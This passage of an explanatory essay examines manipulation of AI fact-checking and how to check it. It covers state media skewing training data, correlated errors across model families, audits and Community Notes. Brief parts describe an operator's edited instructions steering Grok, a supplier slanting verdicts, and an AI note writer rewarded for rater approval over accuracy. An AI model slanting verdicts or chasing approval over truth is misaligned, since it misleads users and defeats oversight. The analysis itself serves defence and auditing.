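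A state can build its preferences into an AI checker. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. Russian chatbots such as GigaChat and YandexGPT censor answers about the war in Ukraine, according to journalists' tests that Asmolov cites. The Russian chatbots also avoid subjects sensitive in China, and Chinese models limit discussion of Russian politics. In a NewsGuard audit reported in Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, though this figure is a rough estimate because the audit used only ten claims.

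Asmolov worries most about what happens when each country has its own model. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has called for sovereign national models, and Russia has begun drafting a law to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The danger comes from combining a national model with a ban on the alternatives, because source diversity and outside comparison both fail as safeguards if citizens cannot reach a foreign service. But a country may build its own model simply to have one that works well in its language, and a single service for the whole world would be a greater risk in other ways.

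Asmolov acknowledges that the evidence is partial. The head of the Russian news agency TASS has said that a state-sponsored fact-checking network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this claim as a statement of intent, because it does not prove that such a system is working.

### State influence on services abroad

A government can also affect services that it neither owns nor regulates, through the text their models are trained on. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found text matching Chinese state media in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of a public training dataset. When they further trained an open model on as few as 6,400 documents of such text, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

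Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free.

The researchers concede in Good Authority that none of their studies proves the claim alone. The cross-country pattern is only a correlation, and a favourable answer may be true. But the training experiment shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect, which makes the overall argument persuasive. The original tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the older ones did, so they still retain the text.

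A state can exert influence this way without targeting an AI company, because silencing critics at home also keeps their words out of future training data. Counting website owners would not catch this, because hundreds of separately owned newspapers may all follow the same censor. A better defence is to search in several languages, including those of countries with a free press, and to tell the user when the sources in one language disagree with the rest.

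Asmolov proposes that AI systems stop judging contested political events and instead separate verified facts from disputed interpretations and show how different groups understand what happened. He argues that a state would find such a system harder to exploit, but describes the idea as largely untested. The approach could suit a dispute about the causes of a war, but it would be a poor way to answer who shelled the Ukrainian monastery, because the state responsible benefits if readers think the matter is open. In the HKS study, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claims presented it as one of several "conflicting reports". The approach therefore depends heavily on who decides which facts count as verified.

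### What outside auditors can catch

Outside auditing is the only one of these defences that can look for all three kinds of manipulation, because it tests the service's verdicts instead of relying on the operator's account of how the service works. To check for planted pages, auditors can ask the service about new false stories in several languages. To check for an owner's influence, they can use swap tests to compare how the service treats the owner's companies and their rivals. To check for a government's influence, they can compare the service's answers in Chinese and English. All of these tests can catch bias that came from training, which published instructions cannot reveal.

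A swap test can reveal bias only on the topics it covers. A test on electric cars would miss a bias about rockets, so the auditor should vary the topics and keep some of them secret.

Auditors also need access, and companies can refuse it. In an essay on the blog Balkinization, the journalism scholar Valérie Bélair-Gagnon argues that fact-checking tools often survive only while companies such as Meta and Google share data with them. She wants regulators to make companies give independent researchers access. A legal right to access would protect auditors from an operator that dislikes their findings, though a government that grants access can also choose who receives it. Auditors abroad can at least test any public chatbot, as NewsGuard did with the Chinese chatbots.

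If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as a rating agency paid by a bond issuer. A regulator or a common fund could instead assign and rotate auditors, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Operators would still know that a friendly auditor might be assigned to them again, so the auditor should publish its questions and the service's answers after the test so that others can check the grades.

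## Using models from different families as a check

Between occasional audits, an operator can give every claim to several models and compare their verdicts. The usual advice is to choose models from different families. A family is the set of models that one developer has made from a shared line of training, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. The hope is that models trained separately by different companies will make different mistakes.

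### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries. Suppose each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the jurors err independently. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the jury grows, approaching certainty.

Take three independent checkers that are each right on 90% of claims. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong, and the chance of that is

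3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8% of claims, compared with 10% for one checker. Five checkers would bring it down to 0.9% and nine to 0.09%.

The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each checker is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of nine checkers has a 40% chance of being right about a popular misconception, the majority has only a 27% chance. This can happen even with a model that is right about 90% of all claims, because it can still be wrong about most claims of a particular kind.

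Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a common cause, such as a false report that every checker finds, makes all three wrong on 5% of claims, while each is still right on 90% overall. On the other 95% of claims, each checker must then be wrong about 5.3% of the time. The majority is wrong on

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8% of claims, about twice as many as before. With nine checkers the figure is 5.004%, and no number of further checkers brings it below 5%. Voting removes the scattered errors and leaves the shared ones.

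### The effective number of votes

A simple formula estimates how much of a panel is repetition. Mark each checker's verdict on each claim as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let φ be the average correlation between the marks of two checkers. If *v* is the variance of one checker's marks, the average mark of *k* independent checkers has a variance of *v*/*k*. For correlated checkers the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)φ. The number of independent checkers whose average would vary equally is therefore

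effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Every checker counts fully when φ is 0, and the whole panel counts as one checker when φ is 1. For values in between, the panel can never count as more than 1/φ checkers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives these values:

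| Models on the panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes at φ = 0.391 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the first three accounted for most of that. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, but Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%.

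Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases instead of once in eleven.

The result held up when Kohli varied the test. Two other sets of sentence pairs gave 2.4 and 2.5 effective votes, and a task in which the models chose the better of two chatbot answers gave 2.0. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. More elaborate ways of counting the votes, such as giving more weight to the more accurate models, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

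None of these tasks was fact-checking. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another resembles one step of a verification service's work, deciding whether a page supports a claim, but it involves no search and little knowledge of the world. Kohli also picked many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" were only departures from a narrow majority. That explains little of the result, because the models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

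Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same material, about twice as many as the models. There were no fixed panels of people to study, so Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each pair. The estimate also favours people because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of them said, so a mistake that nearly everyone made would have counted as correct. People may well be more independent than models, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much more.

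The closest evidence on fact-checking itself comes from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models from eight families the same packets of evidence on 293 claims. The reference verdict was "supported" or "refuted" for 215 claims. On 26 of these, at least seven of the ten models ended up answering that there was not enough information. If the models had abstained independently at the same overall rate, fewer than one claim would be expected to have that many abstentions. The study did not check whether each packet was sufficient, so some of the abstentions may have been justified. Either way, answers from a second and third model added very little on those claims.

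### Why different companies' models make the same mistakes

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence task. Each program ran on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions could be much less reliable than the usual calculation suggested, though not that they were useless.

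Language models find some of the same cases hard too, and they share much of their training text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even independent people would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a user who gets the same wrong answer from two models is equally misled whatever the reason.

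Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if different companies had built them. One unusual pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. Like the misprints that linked the logarithm tables, their agreement is a good reason to suspect a common origin.

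In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They used a measure that corrects for accuracy and compared only models from different developers. This is awkward for an operator, who wants the most capable models on the panel.

The trend is less alarming than it sounds, because better models make fewer mistakes in total. If two checkers are wrong on shares *p* and *q* of claims, they are both wrong on

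pq + φ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

If two checkers are each wrong on 20% of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on 7.2% of claims. If each is wrong on 5% and the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong on 2.6%. The more accurate pair shares fewer errors, but each checker is less useful as a check on the other. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time, compared with about a third of the time for the less accurate pair.

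*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. It read the models' judgements from their internal activity and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the judgements and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, going from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first method and from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator learns much more from testing specific pairs than from checking which companies made the models.

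A test of legal knowledge supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When the researchers grouped the models by how often their answers matched, the groups reflected ability rather than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

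Asking one model repeatedly is a poorer check than asking a model from a second family. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 people had models answer each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Newer models would get more of the questions right, but they can still repeat the same mistake.

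### The all-wrong rate

Average correlation describes pairs of checkers, so it can miss some of the behavior of a panel of three or more. In two example panels of three, each checker is wrong on 10% of claims and any two checkers are both wrong on 4%, so φ is 0.33 and the formula gives 1.8 effective votes for each panel.

| Share of claims on which | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| No checker is wrong | 82% | 78% |
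| Exactly one is wrong | 6% | 18% |
| Exactly two are wrong | 12% | 0% |
| All three are wrong | 0% | 4% |
| The majority is wrong | 12% | 4% |

The majority vote in panel A is less accurate than any single checker on the panel, even though every claim is judged correctly by at least one of them. Panel B's majority vote is far more accurate, but no checker is right on 4% of claims.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, builds on this point. Many systems combine models by selecting one of their answers, whether by a vote, by a router that sends each question to the model likeliest to know, or by trying a cheap model before an expensive one. If every model is wrong, there is no right answer to select. So

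accuracy of any such system ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate,

where the all-wrong rate is the share of claims on which every model on the panel is wrong. Chen proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate, as the two panels illustrate.

Chen measured how often all models fail on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A perfect router could therefore have solved at most 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% interval for the failure rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on five, or 7.9%, with an interval from 2.6% to 17.6%.

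A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on only 2.1% of the mathematics problems. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The prediction matched the actual rate for panels of two, but fell steadily further below it as the panel grew. Pairwise correlations are therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a pair, but they make large panels look more reliable than they are.

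How often every model fails on the same question also depends on the answer format, because at least one model in a large panel will almost always guess the right letter on a multiple-choice question. On multiple-choice science questions, 52 models never all failed on the same question in 130 tries. When Chen removed the options from questions in the same set and asked for written answers, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%).

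The same illusion can arise with verification services, since "true", "false" and "mixed" are also a short list of options. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues write that the group collectively "knows" the answer. But 15 models guessing independently among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A low all-wrong rate on true-or-false claims therefore doesn't show whether any model did more than guess, though a high rate is a problem in any format because it means the models often fail together.

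### Choosing the members

The best guide to choosing models is a record of which ones get the same claims wrong in the operator's own work. An operator that has already paid people to judge a random sample of 400 verdicts can run every candidate model on the same 400 claims and record which models get each claim wrong.

Suppose the best candidate is wrong on 28 of them, or 7%, and all three models in a proposed panel that includes it are wrong on 12, or 3%. The panel can improve on its best member by at most four percentage points, however the operator combines the votes. With only 12 such cases, the true rate at which all three are wrong could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 5.2%, so the maximum gain might be under two points. If that isn't worth the cost of two more models, the operator can decide against the panel before building it.

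The members should also be about equally accurate. Chen tested all 455 panels of three that can be drawn from 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than the panel's best member, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When the members were similarly accurate, three different models did better than three answers from the single best model, by 2.7 points on average. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made the panel more accurate.

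Some tests can detect errors that models share without anyone knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models each claim and its opposite, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because the statements can't both be true. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and this test alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The test misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent, so passing it doesn't prove that the models are independent. The operator also has to write proper opposites, which is easy for numbers and hard for a claim such as "the minister misled parliament".

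Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program, because texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. They then subtracted the similarity that remains when each text's characters are shuffled, which removes the effect of length and character frequency. The result reflects how similarly the two models put their sentences together.

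Models that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the link was modest. In a practical test, panels of five models answered by majority vote. The 200 most diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other panels of equal ability. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning helped less.

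A reduction of one in ten is small, and the questions came from exams and puzzles rather than rumours and news. The result was also weaker with some other compression programs. But the measure costs little and uses only ordinary output, so an operator could use it to narrow forty candidate models to a shortlist before paying people to judge claims.

He and Yu's simulations suggested that giving the members different evidence may matter more than any choice of model. Models that all read the same search results have a structural cut of one, whichever companies made them, and no model can use a passage that the search never returned. When Pavlíček and colleagues made a system search full collections instead of small stores of pre-selected evidence, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

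An operator could let one member search the news, give another only official statistics and court records, and have a third work from published fact-checks. However, each member would then see less evidence. The member with the statistics can't assess a fake photograph, for example, and the rule for combining verdicts has to count that as an abstention, not as a vote against the claim.

The members should also work without seeing one another's verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers and found that the graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A second model that only reviews the first one's verdict is likely to be lenient where the two share a weakness.

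### What agreement and disagreement are worth

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing models for particular applications, says that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement is strong evidence that someone should check it. Its testers found their first wrongly accepted translation because a second model, which they had tried only to save money, gave a different result.

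In Kohli's data, the majority answer was right on 90.9% of the questions where all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the rest. A service that answered only when all nine agreed would have been far more reliable than one that followed the majority, but it would have declined 68% of the questions, more than fact-checkers could review by hand. Ordinary claims are probably easier than Kohli's sentence pairs, but Grok and Perplexity still differed on almost half of the posts that both rated.

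Some systems already work this way. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, accepts a label automatically when two models agree and sends the rest to people. It multiplies the two models' error rates to get an upper limit on the rate of undetected errors. For two checkers that are each wrong on 5% of claims, the limit would be 0.25%. With the correlation that Kohli measured, the real figure would be 2.1%, more than eight times as high. Multiplying the rates is less dangerous for documents, because two models that both misread a word may well misread it differently, while two wrong verdicts on a true-or-false claim always match.

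Abstaining when the panel is split does nothing about a common cause. Return to the three checkers that are each right on 90% of claims, and let the service give a verdict only when all three agree:

| | Independent errors | Common cause on 5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that get a verdict | 73% | 86% |
| Wrong verdicts, as a share of those given | 0.14% | 5.8% |

With independent errors, requiring unanimity almost eliminates mistakes. With the common cause, it sends 14% of claims to human reviewers, and the verdicts users receive are still wrong 5.8% of the time, the same as under a simple majority vote. Tieman and Markou found a similar pattern in practice when they required four of five models to agree. The more diverse panels answered fewer questions, but their answers were no more accurate than those of other panels.

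The operator should therefore send human reviewers the claims on which the panel splits and a small random sample of those on which it agrees. Only the sample can reveal errors that all the models share. If reviewers find that 6% of the sampled verdicts are wrong, the operator can tell users to expect about that error rate in the service's unanimous verdicts.

The rule also needs more than a vote count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a panel abstain when the evidence is thin, the vote is unstable or the leading answer fails an independent check. It also recommends that the system store the individual votes and the reason for abstaining. For a verification service, an independent check might mean confirming that the cited page exists and contains the figure in the verdict. An ordinary program can do this without being affected by the models' misconceptions.

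Disagreement between models can also help decide when to pay for a stronger one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how unlikely the first model's answer is according to a second model, and passes the question to a stronger model when the answer is very unlikely. This catches many errors at low cost. But if a claim has misled all the models, the stronger one may only confirm the mistake with more confidence.

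### When the best single model beats the panel

A serious objection is that an operator may pay for a panel of models and get worse verdicts than the best model would give alone. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Kohli's panel of nine judges scored 77.7% and 88.7% on the two other sets of sentence pairs, while the best single judge scored 84.2% and 91.2%. Chen found that combining models rarely beats the best one unless the system can identify which model to trust on which question, and four attempts to build a router that does this gained almost nothing.

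Part of the answer is that somebody has to know which model is best, and these studies identified it only afterwards, from the correct answers. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged 74.6%, so the majority vote beat the average by almost ten points, and it did better than 11 of the 15. A buyer who has no test results and picks one well-known model may do worse than the vote. But once the operator has tested the candidates on its own claims, which it ought to do anyway, the objection is largely right as far as accuracy goes, and the operator should let the best model give the verdicts.

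The stronger reply is that a second family provides more than accuracy on a benchmark. A benchmark tests each model when it is available and nobody has tampered with it. A service has to keep working after a bad update, during an outage, or when someone at the supplier has edited the instructions, and a score of 90.5% on a test in October doesn't measure whether it will.

Suppose the main model is wrong on 5% of true-or-false claims, a model from a second family is wrong on 8%, and both are wrong on 3%. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, which happens on 70 of every 1,000 claims. If an update raises the main model's error rate to 15% and the share that both get wrong to 5%, disagreements rise to 130 per 1,000. By chance alone the count would vary by only about eight either way, so a service that handles 1,000 claims a day could notice the change within a day, without any human judgements.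 Like the running chart of errors, a rise in disagreements does not show the cause, but the operator can use it to decide when to run the regression set. Anthropic took weeks to trace the decline of Claude Code in 2026. Users who had been running a rival tool on the same tasks would at least have had something to compare it with.

The second model doesn't need a vote to serve as a check. The best model can give every verdict while the second evaluates the same claims in the background, or a tenth of them if money is short. The objection is right that accuracy matters, and this arrangement preserves it.

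Manipulation by a supplier works much like a bad update. In May 2025, edited instructions made Grok bring up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The edit affected only Grok, so a model from another company would have kept answering the questions people asked. A subtler change is harder to catch. If a supplier slants its model's verdicts on one of its own businesses, and that business comes up in two out of 1,000 claims, the total number of disagreements between models will hardly change. The operator has to count disagreements separately for such topics, especially for claims about its suppliers and their owners.

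Outages are the simplest case. A supplier whose model is unavailable 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If a second supplier is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes independence, and the two suppliers are not independent if they rent computers in the same data centre. The operator also has to test the second model beforehand, because during an outage users will rely on its verdicts alone and nobody will be free to check them.

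No experiment described here measures how much protection models from different families provide, and that protection has clear limits. Planted web pages can reach every model that searches the web. Developers may also train their models on one another's output, which would make the families more alike over time. A panel protects users only from the companies that supply its models. The operator still picks the models, writes their instructions and decides what happens when they disagree, so an owner who wants a particular verdict can change all of them at once.

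## Spreading trust over many people and institutions

Some designs also guard against the operator by giving part of the decision to people it does not employ. Volunteers can rate corrections, outsiders can watch a public log, users can vouch for one another, and token holders can vote on the answer with money at stake. People have tried all four at scale, and each has failed in a characteristic way.

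### How Community Notes decides what to display

Contributors to X's Community Notes rate each proposed note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X accepts a note only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, a method called bridging. If X averaged the ratings instead, the larger political camp would decide every dispute.

The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

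predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's helpfulness, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The program finds the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without labels for who is on the left or right. The resulting scale still closely matches political ideology, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

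A rater who likes nearly every note has a high leniency term, so their approval adds little to any one note. The product of the viewpoints accounts for the approval a note gets from its own side. The term iₙ measures the remaining approval, and X judges the note on that term. The basic threshold in X's published guide is 0.40, though X also applies other rules and runs more than one version of the model.

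Suppose the overall average is 0.2, every rater has average leniency, and raters have a viewpoint of either −1 (left) or +1 (right).

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note's own helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating from the right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from the left | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average if 90% of raters are on the right | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Displayed at a threshold of 0.40 | No | Yes |

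Raters on the right like both notes equally, and the two averages are close. Only note B appears, because the left likes it too.

The program also pulls each note's helpfulness term towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome the pull. If the pull equalled five extra ratings of zero, a note whose ratings alone would give it 0.6 would score 0.3 after five ratings, 0.4 after ten and 0.55 after fifty. This stops a handful of early raters from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes that few people see.

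The notes that do appear have a fairly good record. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and another in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, but other researchers did both studies. Vaccines have plenty of good sources, though, so notes on other subjects may be less accurate. Bridging also cannot detect a mistake that both sides share, and the wrong note about the No Kings protest footage passed the same test as the accurate ones.

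### Why most notes never appear

From September 2025 to March 2026, contributors to X's Community Notes wrote 423,915 notes, and X displayed about one in ten. The figures come from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulating such systems. Nearly 80% of the notes written by people were still waiting for more ratings.

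Some of these notes lack raters. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of waiting notes have fewer than ten ratings, in effect the minimum for display. Others have plenty of ratings, but only from one side, so a filter holds them back. R Street sorted the roughly 22,500 waiting notes written by AI writers into these two groups and found that 7,040 had too few raters. By that count, the filter was holding back most of the notes, and recruiting more raters would not free those.

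*Needs More Ratings* (2026) proposes displaying a note once it has the kind of support that X's algorithm accepted for earlier notes, even if few people have rated it. In late 2025, X added a second scoring model for notes with fewer ratings. Both changes would get more corrections to readers but would require trusting smaller groups of raters.

More than a quarter of the notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied (2,981 notes) could never appear, because they confirmed that a post was accurate and X does not display confirmations. Corrections also come late, with the typical displayed note appearing 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post.

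Requiring agreement from both sides also gives each side a veto. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug injections and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked its 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Other people's ratings may have contributed, but the magazine's researchers found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and another. A partisan group can block a note this way much more easily than it can get its own published, because publication requires approval from its opponents.

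### The field trial of an AI note writer

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which human contributors then rate. Li and Bakker built one such system and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. When users flagged a post as potentially misleading, Grok searched the web and X for evidence. A second model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system declined to write notes for 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because it lacked evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

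On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Li and Bakker's model estimates a similar advantage among raters on the left, but only about 0.01 among raters on the right. Their conclusion that the AI did better with raters across the political spectrum is true of the averages, but a system built on agreement between left and right benefits much less from an advantage found mainly in the centre and left than from one both sides share.

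Although the AI's notes were rated better, X displayed 13.1% of them and 18.0% of the human notes. The AI had to wait for users to flag a post, while people could write immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and the human notes received a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for the AI's. To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in the number that would have qualified for display was too small to rule out chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time.

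Raters praised the AI's sources more often and complained of bias less often. They also called its notes unnecessary more often (37% of critical ratings, against 26% for the other notes), frequently because the AI had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim. They marked the two kinds of note as incorrect about equally often. The trial shows that an AI can write notes people find helpful, but it provides little evidence about whether those notes are more accurate, because nobody independently checked which notes were true.

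Li and Bakker's comparison is a better guide to quality than R Street Institute's because it compares AI and human notes on the same posts. R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and only 8.9% of human ones, which seems to contradict the trial, but it counted all notes, on whatever posts their writers chose. AI writers are allowed to write only on posts they consider misleading, whereas nearly 18% of the human notes said that a post was not misleading. Leaving those out would raise the human figure to about 11%. Much of the remaining gap may come from which posts each group picks.

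### One company now writes half the notes

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes on X, according to Indicator. By June, a single system, the Community Writer, accounted for 52%. Miller and colleagues built the system and work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind both X and Grok. The Community Writer runs on two versions of Grok and operates several accounts, so some of the eight contributors Indicator counted were probably X's own.

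The Community Writer has no special access, and people still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with raising the daily number of displayed notes by 86% in a year. But raters can only choose among proposed notes, and on 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI's note, but it would also happen if contributors had stopped bothering to write their own.

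The writer also learns from the raters. SpaceXAI trained one of the two Grok versions on past ratings, and another model discards drafts it predicts raters won't find helpful. After publication, a further model monitors the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three. This saves volunteers' time, but it also rewards the system for writing what raters approve of, and approval tracks accuracy only to the extent that raters check the facts. Where they don't, a system that proposes 41% of all notes will produce some that win approval without being accurate, even if nobody intends it to.

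Readers mainly lose a second opinion. Somebody who doubts Grok's reply under a post and looks for a Community Note will now often find one that Grok wrote. Changes to Grok's instructions have already altered its replies on X three times. The Community Writer has its own instructions, which SpaceXAI publishes, but a fault in the underlying model could affect both the reply and the note. The human raters would then be the only independent check. Volunteers still write notes on posts that the AI does not cover, as in the 30% of posts where only people had proposed notes.

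It is uncertain how long volunteers will keep contributing to Community Notes on X. Indicator reported in October 2025 that between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, but that the number had mostly fallen in 2025. It also reported that the top 1% of contributors had written almost a third of the helpful notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that contributors leave the programme and that a growing majority of notes go unpublished. The programme is already open to every X user, so it cannot replace those who leave by widening eligibility.

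Grok may have drawn volunteers away from Community Notes. In a study described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used the three months before Grok's arrival to project how participation would have developed without it. Over the next three months, requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Three months is a short basis for a projection, however, and anything else that changed on X at the same time would look like an effect of Grok. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes and suspect that people use chatbots instead, but they do not claim to have shown the cause. R Street's counts are more reassuring, with human volume holding at 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through the winter of 2025–26. The evidence makes a loss of volunteers plausible but does not show how much of it Grok caused.

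### DigiNotar and the public log

These studies of Community Notes rely entirely on data that X publishes, including the notes, the ratings and the scoring program. Few other services let outsiders look so closely. Website security is an example of an industry that had to start publishing data.

When a browser connects to a bank's site, it must check that the site belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority vouches for this by signing a digital certificate. Browsers trust a long list of these authorities, and for years any of them could issue a valid certificate for any site. Spreading trust this way is no safer than trusting one authority, because an attacker needs to break into only one of them. Each authority added to the list is another single point of failure.

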